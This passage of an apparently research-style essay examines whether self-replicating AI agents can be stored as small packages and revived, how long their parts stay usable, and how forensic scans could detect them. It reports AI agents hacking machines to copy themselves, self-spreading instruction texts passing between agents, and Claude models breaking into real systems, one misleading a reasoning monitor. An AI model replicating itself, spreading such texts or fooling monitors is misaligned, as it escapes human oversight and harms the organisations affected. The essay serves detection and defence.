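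The original agent and each copy answered the same 50 questions, and the original then had to pick out its own answer from each pair. If it could not tell the answers apart, it should be right about 25 times for each copy.

| Source of the other answer | Correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The original itself, as a control | 26 |
| Fresh GPT-4o, trained on the conversations, with the prompt | 29 |
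| Llama, trained on the conversations, with the prompt | 26 |
| Untrained GPT-4o, with the prompt | 11 |
| Any of three GPT-4o versions, without the prompt | 48 to 50 |

The prompt made the biggest difference, since the original nearly always recognised its own answer when the other model had no prompt. But the prompt alone did not produce a close match. Against untrained GPT-4o with the prompt, the original chose wrongly 39 times out of 50. That is more often than guessing would explain, so it could tell the answers apart but kept mistaking the other model's answer for its own. A few pages of text may be enough to rebuild an agent that always ran on standard weights, but not one whose character depends partly on private training.

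The two trained copies did better, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. A score of 29 correct answers out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. The result also depended on how the researchers worded the question. With an earlier wording, the original preferred the Llama version's answers to its own 74% of the time. The test covered only conversation, and a persona can sound right and still forget details of its work, such as the Wednesday noon deadline for the attendance list.

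An agent could in theory reduce its footprint by storing its training conversations instead of an adapter and repeating the training after waking. The conversations contain 600 messages, which would take up about 600 KB at 1 KB each, compared with 34 MB for a typical adapter. Retraining would require much more computing than loading an adapter, and the resulting model would be similar to the old one but not identical.

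### From live copies to stored packages

The conditions in these experiments favoured the agents. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's researchers accept much of this, stressing that the targets had weak defences and that the agents knew which machines to attack. They tested whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether agents would choose to.

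O'Reilly also pointed out that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. This objection applies less to an agent that copies itself without the weights, but the new machine still has to get them from somewhere unless the agent uses an endpoint.

Palisade's second and third rounds come closest to restarting a dormant agent. After a successful replication, Air and colleagues saved a snapshot of the target's disk. They later loaded the snapshot as a new host, where their test software restarted the agent with a prompt. Ten of 114 such runs in the second round, and six of the 94 runs without a refusal in the third, led to another working replica. This shows that a complete agent can be stored as files and run again. However, the snapshots were large because they included the full weights, and the study doesn't describe any period of dormancy before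 the restart.

In a separate test without snapshots, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B passed through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It copied its weights, its scaffold and the original prompt at each step. No human intervened after the first prompt, but a running agent always started the next one.

The agents that noticed missing packages or found the weights on Hugging Face could do so because they already had a model running. If a dormant agent's first connection to a model fails, for example because the model has moved to a new address, nothing is running that could look for another.

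None of these studies reports an experiment in which researchers stored an agent's private files without the weights and restarted the agent weeks later. Such a delay would add problems such as expired tokens and withdrawn downloads. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, and we can only infer from those results that a small package can become the same working agent again.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. In June, the secretary could send her agent 30 test messages about absences and late arrivals, save the resulting attendance list and restore the agent's notes to their earlier state. She would then repeat these steps to see how much the list varies between runs of the same agent. In September, she would rebuild the agent from its private files on a clean computer, send the same 30 messages and check whether the new list differed from the two June lists more than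 those lists differed from each other.

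## How long does a stored package stay usable?

Three months is a short time for an agent to be dormant. If the choir's secretary moved away and nobody opened her backup for three years, the text files in it would be unchanged, but other people maintain almost everything else the agent needs. The developer could withdraw the model, OpenClaw's file formats could change, and the calendar service could revoke the token.

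These parts age at different speeds. If the agent needs all of them and they fail independently, the chance that it still works after a time t is the product of the separate chances:

P(t) = P_weights(t) × P_software(t) × P_credentials(t) × P_accounts(t) × P_start(t)

The last factor represents whatever is meant to restart the agent. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so one short-lived part can make the whole package useless.

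Extra copies make a model more likely to stay available. If each of n independent copies survives with probability s, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Three copies that each have a 67% chance of lasting three years give a 96% chance that the model is still available then. But if an agent needs three keys and each has a 64% chance of still working, the chance that all three work is only 26%. The 67% figure comes from data on public models, and the 64% figure comes from data on leaked keys.

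### Do public weights stay public?

Most people download open weights from a hub, a website that stores models under their publishers' names. The largest is Hugging Face, where *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted about 2.1 million models. Others include ModelScope and OpenCSG. A publisher can delete a model's page, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it again as a mirror. People can also share weights peer-to-peer, sending pieces of the files directly to one another without a central page that could be deleted. The files stay available as long as the participants still online have all the pieces between them. Meta's first LLaMA weights spread this way in March 2023, although Meta had meant them only for approved researchers.

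Models are commonly deleted from Hugging Face. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly snapshots of the site from March to July 2025. On average, 6,190 of about 1.8 million models disappeared each week, while 27,311 new ones appeared. If that loss rate of 0.34% a week held constant, about 16% of the models would be gone after a year and 41% after three.

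Most of the deleted models had no recorded connection to any other. There were about 50,000 base models, meaning models from which somebody had derived at least one other, and they disappeared at a rate of 127 a week. At that rate, one in eight would be gone within a year and a third within three years. The 67% figure is the share that would remain after three years.

The projection extends four months of data to three years, and it is probably too pessimistic for a well-known model. The ten largest model families on Hugging Face had about 174,000 members and lost 238 a week, or 0.14%, which is less than half the overall rate. Nine of the ten largest families in the first snapshot were still in the top ten in the last. In an older count, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 language-model repositories (0.2%)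 became inaccessible during the study.

Deleting a model's page matters less if copies exist elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted copies of models whose refusal training had been removed. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per original, and concluded that the models persist whatever happens to the originals. But 10a Labs inferred this from the number of copies and did not track deleted originals to see which models survived. An AI model sorted the repositories, and no human checked a sample of its decisions.

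The copies are also less independent than the formula assumes. Three accounts made 52% of them, and one of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average, since one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies.

### What happened to two withdrawn models

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* adds that the company, which sold access to hosted models, was already running the model when Microsoft withdrew it.

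Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was still available about two years after its official removal. The company Runway took it off Hugging Face in August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A Stanford researcher had asked for models that could still produce child abuse images to be withdrawn. In November 2025, a community copy on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads. Another mirror, labeled a copy of the deprecated original in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026.

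Programs that looked for the model under its old name had trouble. Shortly after the removal, the Hugging Face user dn6 explained that one common way of loading the model would still work for people with a saved copy, but everyone else had to enter the name of another repository. One user asking for support, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the missing page for a licence problem until somebody pointed to a copy. A person can quickly switch to another copy, but a startup script that contains only the old name would fail.

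Users sometimes organise to copy models before a site removes them. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

All these models had users who wanted to keep them. A fine-tuned model that a dozen people have downloaded could vanish without anyone uploading it again or reporting the loss. A popular base model will therefore probably remain available for years, but less popular public models may not.

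### When the exact model has gone

An agent that uses an inference endpoint can lose its model much sooner. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial service, which withdrew four within ten weeks. Eight models on one service are too few for a general rate, but they show that a model can disappear from an endpoint while its weights are still available for download elsewhere.

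If the weights are also gone, the stored hash can verify a copy from another source but cannot restore the model. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive of the removed image generator, offers one file it describes as hash-identical to Runway's original and another converted to a different number format. The converted file would fail the hash check even if its images looked almost the same. The compressed versions that 10a Labs counted would also fail, so a model can remain usable after every exact copy is gone.

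A model's name is less reliable than its hash. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that a request for a model by name usually fails if the publisher has deleted its account and is redirected if the model has moved to a new owner. But somebody else can later register the abandoned name and publish different content under it. An active publisher can also change the files. Chen and colleagues found substantive updates to 8% of models, but the pages of only 0.1% of all models used the field that points to a newer version.

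Whoever restores the agent may have to choose a substitute model, and the documentation doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues examined 378 popular text-generation models and found that, for about a third of those derived from another model, the original was not named. Among the models that need a prompt template, the fixed format that separates instructions from messages, 34% had no published template. Even a capable model may perform badly with the wrong template.

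The substitute may also interpret the agent's instructions differently. If one of the choir's three tenors writes after the attendance list has closed, one model might turn him away and another might make an exception.

Sarkar's experiment gives indirect evidence of how unstable such interpretations can be. Sarkar asked models to break prompts down into labelled rules, conditions and other parts, and repeated each request. The score for two runs was the number of labels they shared divided by the number of distinct labels across both, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no labels in common score 0. On prompts that already marked their rules, the models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. In a second test, 11 models read real agent instruction files without such marks, and the average fell to 0.22. Different names for the same rule explain only a little of this instability, since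 the average rose to only 0.25 after Sarkar standardised the labels.

These scores compare each model with itself, so they don't measure the effect of switching models. A model may also follow a rule reliably without labelling it the same way twice. But the scores show that a larger model from the same family isn't automatically a safe replacement. On the 18 prompts that both models completed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.77 and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.39.

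There is better evidence that scaffolds carry over between models. In the replication experiments, researchers ran many models in a shared scaffold with mixed success, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the older Opus 4.5. However, these experiments measured success at a set task, and there are few direct measurements of whether a newer model would make the same decisions as the old one from the same notes.

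### Software

The scaffold and the inference software rely on packages that other programmers maintain. When they rename a function or drop support for an old graphics driver, a program that worked last year may stop with an error message. A stored list of exact version numbers helps if the old versions are still available and run on the new computer.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found a dependency list in only 30 of 52 code repositories for open language models. The lists had an average of 11.9 entries. If each of 12 packages independently had a 98% chance of still working after a year, the chance that all 12 worked would be 78%.

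*Bolo* (2026), a proposal for a hub of tested models, reports an attempt to run models with the standard code from Hugging Face's official documentation. Many failed, and missing packages were a substantial cause in every type of task. The models were tested at only one point in time, so the results don't distinguish models that had stopped working from those that had never worked with that code.

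Some models also need custom code from their own repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* puts the share at about 1% to 4% of models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. That code can break when the software around it changes, even if the weights are intact.

OpenClaw's storage format has also changed, so someone restoring an old package may have to convert its transcripts and logins or find the old version of the software. The plain-text instructions and notes are more likely to stay usable because people and models can read them without any particular program.

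### Credentials

The best long-term data are on leaked passwords and keys. The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for them, using known key formats and machine learning, and where possible checks with the relevant service whether a key still works. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested in January 2026 the keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

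GitGuardian found that 77% of keys exposed in 2025 were still valid, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the four groups are comparable, most owners who cancel a leaked key do so within the first year or so. A key that remains valid after that is likely to last for several more years. According to GitGuardian, owners leave leaked keys active because the same key is often used in several systems and they are afraid of breaking them.

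An agent's keys may last longer than these if they have never leaked, because their owners have less reason to cancel them. But they may stop working sooner, because developers who publish keys by mistake may be unusually careless about replacing them. The 64% also covers only keys that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, and an examiner who finds a key on a disk has no earlier test to rely on. When GitGuardian analysed 33,185 different secrets that an attack had collected from 6,943 machines, it could confirm that 3,760 (11%) were still valid. That is a minimum, because many kinds of secrets can't be tested automatically.

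Credentials with a built-in expiry date can stop working while the package is stored. GitGuardian and Google matched about 45,000 of a million leaked private keys to trusted website certificates. About half of these keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. Some access tokens expire after an hour, and the scaffold has to use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token. Google cancels refresh tokens that go unused for six months, so a long dormancy can itself end the agent's access.

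### Paid accounts and the starting mechanism

Nobody seems to have measured how long abandoned accounts last, but some limits are easy to calculate. A dormant agent spends nothing on model requests, but a rented server costs money whether or not the agent runs, so a $60 balance pays for a $5-a-month server for one year. The provider may then delete the server, and the package is lost unless another copy exists. Payment cards also expire, usually within a few years.

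Keys exposed on a server can keep working after the server becomes unreachable. GitGuardian found that about 18% of the exposed Docker registries (servers that store packaged software) it had identified became unreachable within weeks, but in several cases the keys they had exposed still worked.

A scheduled task or startup entry depends on one machine and stops working if the owner replaces the computer, reinstalls the operating system or deletes the program it starts. A backup of the workspace alone would not include the task or entry. A person can start the agent on any suitable machine, but has to remember that it exists and want it back.

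### One package over three years

Suppose a package names a popular open-weight model and lists its software versions. It also contains three keys that have no expiry dates and worked on the first day, and it depends on a prepaid server with a startup entry. Nobody touches the package or deliberately cancels its keys.

| Part | After one month | After one year | After three years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
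| Weights at their original address | 99% | 88% | 67% | Data: four months of deletions of base models, projected forward |
| Weights from any source | Almost certain | Very likely | Likely | Partly data: copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted two years |
| Same model on an endpoint, if the agent uses one | Likely | Doubtful | Unlikely | Weak data: eight models on one service |
| Software | Likely | Likely after small repairs | Doubtful without an old version or larger repairs | Judgement |
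| Any one key | Likely | 70–77% | 64–66% | Data: leaked keys |
| All three keys | Likely | 34–46% | 26–29% | Calculated from the row above |
| Prepaid server | Almost certain | Depends on the balance | Unlikely | Judgement |
| Startup entry | Likely | Depends on the server | Unlikely | Judgement |

After three years, this package would probably not start by itself. If somebody started it by hand, it would probably be unable to access at least one of its three accounts. An owner could fix most of this by signing in, requesting new keys and installing current software.

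But the chance that at least one of the three keys still works after three years is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%. The true figure may be lower, because an owner who replaces one key may replace them all at once. Even so, an investigator who finds a three-year-old package that no longer runs should treat its keys as live until someone checks them.

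## What can a scan of stored files look for?

An investigator has to find a package before checking its keys. The model is the easiest part of an agent to find because it is so large. A storage scan (a search of stored files for signs of an agent) for stolen closed weights could stop after finding the model, since any copy outside the developer's control is evidence of theft.

Finding a copy of a popular open-weights model shows only that somebody downloaded it, because the file is byte-for-byte identical to every lawful copy. A dormant agent may not even have a copy, and a search for large files would have found nothing once the choir's secretary had deleted her weights.

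### What model-running software leaves behind

Model files can still point an examiner towards an agent. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined the traces of three programs that run models on personal computers (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp). Ollama names each stored part of a model after its SHA-256 hash and keeps a list of the parts, so an examiner can tell exactly which model the user downloaded. All three programs use the GGUF file format, whose header records the model's architecture, degree of compression and vocabulary, so an examiner can identify a model even if somebody has renamed the file.

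A scan can find traces of a model even after its weights are deleted. For example, LM Studio can leave behind folders named after the model's publisher and repository. Those names may identify the model a dormant agent would download again.

Murtuza also gave each program ten prompts, shut the computer down and searched its disk. LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and answers, with times and model names. It also keeps a separate record of requests from other software, which is how a scaffold contacts its model. The other two programs kept less, and some kinds of use left no prompts on the disk. The tests used software from August 2025, and these programs change quickly.

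### Which agent files stay the same

The scaffold's own files are a better target, since they remain when the model is gone. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same actions in OpenClaw, the configuration, login storage and folder layout were the same every time, but the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied.

A scan is more reliable when it targets the files that ordinary software writes, because the model may word and arrange its own notes differently each time. For example, a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes a line in the file of things to check at each heartbeat. If a secretary asks her agent to remind her about Wednesday's deadline, an examiner who looks only at the scheduled tasks may miss the reminder.

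| Stored part | What is likely to stay constant | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Every byte | Exact hash |
| Released scaffold code and templates | Every byte within one version | Exact hash |
| Configuration and transcripts | Field names and record structure | Pattern rule |
| Credentials | The provider's key format, if it has one | Credential search |
| Instructions and persona | Passages left over from a template | Similarity hash or prompt search |
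| The model's own notes | Perhaps only the subject | Classification by a language model |

Gruber and Hilgert published a tool that extracts OpenClaw's files, along with a machine-readable catalogue of their locations. They also sorted the evidence into five groups (reasoning, identity, knowledge, communication and actions) and checked the scheme against earlier studies of two other systems. All the evidence in those studies fitted the five groups, but the amount differed greatly. The study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, had recovered no lasting memory and no structured record of actions. AutoGen's agents were defined in ordinary Python scripts, so a search for OpenClaw's folder would not find them.

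Gruber and Hilgert found that when OpenClaw starts, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old. An investigator who starts a dormant agent to see what it does could therefore destroy any surviving logs, so it is safer to copy the disk first. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how long OpenClaw's traces last.

### Exact hashes

To search by exact hash, a scanner calculates the hash of every file and looks it up in a list. Changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so the method works only if every byte has stayed the same.

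Lists of known file hashes usually don't include an agent's private files. The choir's attendance notes, for example, exist in one place, and their hash changes with every new entry. An examiner can still use a list of public files to exclude everything that matches OpenClaw's released files. What remains is close to the unique footprint, mixed with the computer owner's other documents.

If an investigator finds an unwanted agent on one server, the hashes of its instruction files can also reveal identical copies on others. Even closely related programs may have different hashes, though. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a report from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, lists 17 different hashes for samples of one malicious program, LameHug.

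### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes part of a file instead of the whole. It combines pieces of text with a condition, such as "at least three of these five field names, in a file smaller than 1 MB". If the rest of the file changes, the rule still matches as long as the condition is met. Analysts often write such rules in YARA, a language made for this purpose.

OpenClaw's configuration and transcripts suit this method because the program writes the same field names for every user. But the rules need maintenance. When the project moved its transcripts into a database, rules written for the old text files stopped matching new installations. Very short files are also hard to match, because a six-word note may contain nothing distinctive enough for a rule.

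A match on OpenClaw's field names shows that somebody has used OpenClaw, as the choir's secretary has, but it doesn't show whether anyone objects to the agent.

### Similarity hashes

Similarity hashes are meant for files that have changed a little. One common kind cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a compact summary of the runs. By comparing two summaries, a scanner can estimate how much the texts share:

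J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of runs in the two files. The top of the fraction counts the runs that both files contain, and the bottom counts the distinct runs in either file, so identical texts score 1.

Suppose the choir's instructions are 200 words long, which gives 196 runs. If the secretary replaces one word in the middle, she changes five runs, so the old and new versions share 191 of 201 runs and score 0.95. The same edit to a 20-word note leaves 11 of 21 runs shared, for a score of 0.52. If she replaces one word in every ten throughout the long version, it scores only 0.32, although a singer would still recognise the instructions.

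Memory files are also hard to match because they grow. A log that has doubled in length scores about 0.5 against its earlier version, even if the old text is unchanged. A scanner can correct for this by measuring the share of the old file's runs that appear in the new one, which in this example is 100%.

Both measures need an earlier version or a related text for comparison. A scan could use OpenClaw's default persona, but it would mainly find other people's ordinary assistants.

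### How much wording survives when agents copy text

Experiments with self-propagating text give some idea of how stable an agent's files are. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL created texts that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. The agents ran in a simple scaffold modelled on OpenClaw. Each had an empty memory file and a persona file, which the scaffold added to the model's instructions at the start of every session.

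An agent carrying the text met a fresh agent and could exchange messages with it. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the files. If the second agent had saved something likely to make it continue the spread, it met a third, and so on for up to ten meetings.

Texts that promoted a belief often drifted as agents retold them in their own words and blended them with OpenClaw's default persona. One text began by promoting American dominance and, after several meetings, became a message about the agents' dependence on the Linux computers they ran on. Drifting texts continued to spread about as well as before, but a similarity search based on the original version would have stopped finding them.

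The texts that kept their content usually included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word. This helps defenders because exact copying produces the constant passages that hashes and pattern rules need. These experiments suggest that it is difficult for a spreading text to keep its original purpose and also be hard to match.

In further experiments, the texts contained instructions for agents to carry out a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared agents that had stored the text in different places.

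| Where the agent stored the text | Share of infected agents | Meetings in which it infected the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 88% | 55% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% |

Agents that stored the text outside the persona file mostly failed because they did not try to pass it on in the next session. An examiner with little time should therefore read the persona file first.

The words "resonance", "echoes", "mirrors", "nodes" and "frequency" also kept appearing in texts on different subjects. Searching for these words would be a poor test on its own, because a choir's written notes could easily mention resonance and echoes, and the texts did not seem to depend on this language to spread. The researchers had used a language model to write and improve the texts, which may account for some of the shared style.

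These agents were never dormant for long, since one session followed another. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts at spreading but no evidence that any was very successful. In the laboratory, a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections.

### Searching for credentials

Some companies build a recognisable marker into their API keys. OpenAI's contain an eight-character string that spells "OpenAI" in Base64, an encoding with 64 symbols. There are 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible strings of that length, so the expected number of accidental matches in a terabyte of random Base64 text is about 0.004. A match is therefore very likely to be a key, or something made to look like one.

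Many passwords and tokens have no such marker, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. They can measure this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. English prose has about 4 bits per character by this measure, and a long random Base64 string comes close to 6. But a 20-character password cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if every character is different. Short secrets are hard to tell from words by entropy alone, so a scanner also has to use other clues, such as the word "token" next to the string.

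SentinelLABS searched for markers of API keys to find malware that calls a language model. In a search covering a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, its YARA rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and many probably came from developers who left a key in their software by mistake. About half the files were Android apps, some of them malicious for reasons unrelated to the key.

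To narrow the results, the researchers grouped files that shared keys and began with those with the most keys, because they had noticed that known malware carried spare keys. The samples of LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the hacking group APT28 in July 2025, contained 284 different Hugging Face keys between them. These came from a collection of leaked credentials that had been around since 2023.

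This slow process uncovered a previously unknown program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code to control a computer remotely. SentinelLABS named it MalTerminal. It contains an address for OpenAI's service that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it by then. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

The search for keys depended on the malware using a commercial model service. An agent that runs open weights on its own hardware doesn't need a model provider's key. A credential search could still find its keys for email, calendars or rented servers, but many ordinary programs use those too, so a match is weak evidence of an AI agent.

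### Prompts inside programs

PromptLock is a closer match for an agent built on open weights. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced it on 27 August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. According to SecurityWeek, PromptLock sent prewritten prompts to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply.

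PromptLock turned out to be a university project. On 3 September, ESET added that the researchers behind an academic study had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* names doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues as its creators. The confusion began when the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The study, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), lists the prototype's lack of persistence (any way to remain active on a machine) among its limitations. PromptLock is therefore evidence about finding stored prompts, but it doesn't show that criminals use dormant agents.

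PromptLock's need for a model left a recognisable trace. Ordinary ransomware contains harmful code that a scanner can match. PromptLock's model wrote much of its harmful code anew on each run, so the code could differ every time, but the prompts requesting it had to be in the program from the start. Some prompts included warnings about mistakes to avoid in the scripting language. Such advice is unusual in a compiled program, because the computer can't use it and the program's users never see it.

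In its second search, SentinelLABS looked through programs and scripts for typical prompt phrases and for the message formats that model services expect. It then extracted the prompts, had a language model score each one for malicious intent, and read those with the highest scores. The finds included tools for breaking into networks and one for adding security flaws to working code. SentinelLABS says the method identified a large quantity of malware but gives no total or error rate.

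The search also had two advantages that a scan for dormant agents would lack. People upload files to VirusTotal because they already suspect them, and a paragraph of English instructions stands out inside a program. The choir agent's instructions are in a text file among many others on the disk, and a line such as "The list closes on Wednesday at noon" could come from an email to the singers. A prompt search may recognise a long instruction file that opens by giving the model a role, but a short memory note doesn't have that recognisable form.

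### Classification by a language model

A language model can classify a file by its meaning, so it may recognise a paraphrase that hashes and pattern rules would miss. It still needs enough text to infer a purpose. For example, no reader could tell whether an agent or a person wrote the line "ask about Thursday".

Papadopoulos and colleagues used this method to measure the results of an experiment with teams of six coding agents. A language model read each agent's final memory file and scored it from 0 to 3 for signs of the planted belief. Only a 3 counted as an infection. The researchers had considered judging the agents' full activity or questioning them afterwards, but found those measures noisier. Memory files can evidently reveal which beliefs an agent has adopted. However, the judge had guidelines written for each belief, and someone scanning an unfamiliar disk would have to search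 for something much less specific.

The classifier's result also depends on which model reads the file. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 started up with one of the self-propagating texts in its persona file, it identified the text as a worm, removed it and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often followed the texts instead. These models were acting as agents, and a model instructed to classify a file might do better, but the text it reads can still influence it.

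### Anthropic's search of its own records

In the largest published search of this kind, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July 2026.

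That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven test runs in all, and no others of similar or greater severity.

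Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about them, so the result cannot show how many unknown ones the search would have missed. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Filtering the text first makes a search this large affordable. Suppose a computer holds 1 GB of text, which is about 250 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read all of it for $250. If a simple filter passed on only 2% of the text, the model's cost would fall to $5. But the model never reads what the filter drops, so the filter has to look for a feature that the agent's files have.

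Anthropic also tested monitors that judge a model by its written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated that description as true. A classifier that reads an agent's notes could make the same mistake if the notes describe harmful work as harmless. The classifier should also use evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own description, such as which accounts the keys open and what the scheduled tasks would run.

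### Other people's disks

Anthropic's task was easier than searching the world's computers. The company had already collected the transcripts, knew their format and could read them all. Contact with a public address was an unusually good clue for the first stage, because the tests were supposed to be offline. It would be a weaker clue on a home computer, where web addresses are common. When the meaning of a transcript was unclear, Anthropic could rerun the model from that point with altered evidence and see what it did.

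Nobody has comparable access to private disks. A search may need the owner's consent or a warrant, and Murtuza points out that stored prompts can contain medical, financial and other confidential information unrelated to an investigation. The files also come in many formats, and a dormant agent adds no new records that could draw attention to it.

Some of the files will be encrypted, which makes their contents look like random bytes and leaves hashes, rules and classifiers with no readable content to compare. High entropy is weak evidence of encryption, because compressed photographs and archives look random too. A cooperative owner can unlock the computer's disk for the scan. An encrypted agent needs its key to run, so either a person must supply the key or a readable program must be able to obtain it.

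A company can scan its own laptops more easily than an outsider can, because it can usually get permission and unlock the disks. It can also keep a list of the agents its staff are allowed to run. The scanner can then report every agent that isn't on the list, without having to determine from a few pages of text whether the agent is dangerous, and a person can ask the laptop's user about it. How often these reports turn out to be harmless depends on how rare unwanted agents are.

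## How often would a scan flag harmless files?

If a scan covered millions of computers, nearly all its alarms would probably be false. Unwanted dormant agents are rare, if they exist at all, while people who use agents lawfully have the same kinds of prompts, memory files and keys on their disks. A scanner could find every stored agent and still be unable to tell which ones are unwanted.

### Lawful agents leave the same files

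*MATRA* (2026) models a realistic OpenClaw installation. In it, a developer who runs a small online booking service keeps the agent on a workstation and sends it instructions over Telegram. OpenClaw's credentials folder holds an API key for Claude, and the workspace holds the service's source code and a file of database passwords and other keys. An examiner who knew nothing about the developer would see an AI agent with access to a customer database.

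Instructions for coding agents are also common. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which contain instructions for coding agents working on a project. At least one of these files appeared in 26.3% of the repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median project had 818 words of instructions, or about 5 KB. Nearly 80% of the projects had rules about the agent's own behaviour, and a similar share prohibited something. A text file of instructions for an AI is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual.

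These percentages are shares of projects, not computers. Anyone who downloads a whole project also gets its instruction file, so a disk can contain instructions for an agent that its owner has never run. Such files are probably rarer in less popular projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found agent configuration files in 8.45% of 10,008 repositories with both high and low star counts. Even that figure may be too high for GitHub as a whole, because some of the searches used to build the sample looked for agent files by name.

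OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, consist mostly of written instructions. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) searched 64,324 skills from the public registry ClawHub for signs of sensitive capabilities and found at least one in 85% of them. More than half mentioned running commands on the computer, and a similar share mentioned network access. The registry had recorded 62 million downloads by June 2026, so a scan for such phrases would flag ordinary skills on many disks.

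### How many computers have an agent?

There is no reliable count of OpenClaw installations. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, but a star only shows that somebody liked or bookmarked the project.

Most other figures cover control panels visible from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. Censys had found 85,478 panels by 7 April, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a claim of more than 500,000 in late March, about six times the April count. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios story, gives just over 54,000 for October.

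All these counts leave out people who keep OpenClaw private, as its designers intended. *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) reports that Tencent Cloud alone had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on one of its server products by March. A total of several hundred thousand installations is therefore plausible, though this is only an inference.

If the October figure is right, about 31,000 panels disappeared from public view in six months. Some owners may have closed off access, but others probably lost interest and left the files in place. Their assistants would then be dormant agents with no harmful purpose.

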